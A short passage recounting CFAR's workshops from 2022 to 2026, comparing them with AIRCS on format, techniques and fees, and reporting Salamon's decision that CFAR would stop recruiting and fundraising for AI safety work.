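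CFAR ran experimental workshops in Prague in 2022. *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025) describes a shorter event at a summer camp that encouraged the staff to do more. In November 2025, CFAR held its first mainline workshop since 2022, according to its *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*. A second followed in Texas in January 2026. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene) announces a third in the San Francisco Bay Area for September 30 to October 4, 2026.

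These workshops resemble AIRCS in some ways. They last 4.5 days, and participants live together and learn some of the same techniques, including Focusing and the inner simulator. But they are open to people with no interest in AI, and participants are charged fees. CFAR priced the first two at $2,000 to $5,000, depending mostly on income, and offered financial aid to some people who couldn't afford it. It hoped the fees would roughly cover its costs. MIRI's sponsorship had helped cover the costs of AIRCS.

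In the late 2025 post, Salamon also wrote that CFAR no longer aimed to recruit people for AI safety work and would stop asking for money on that basis. She didn't know whether CFAR could survive financially without this argument. If it couldn't, she planned to close it rather than go back to the old approach.
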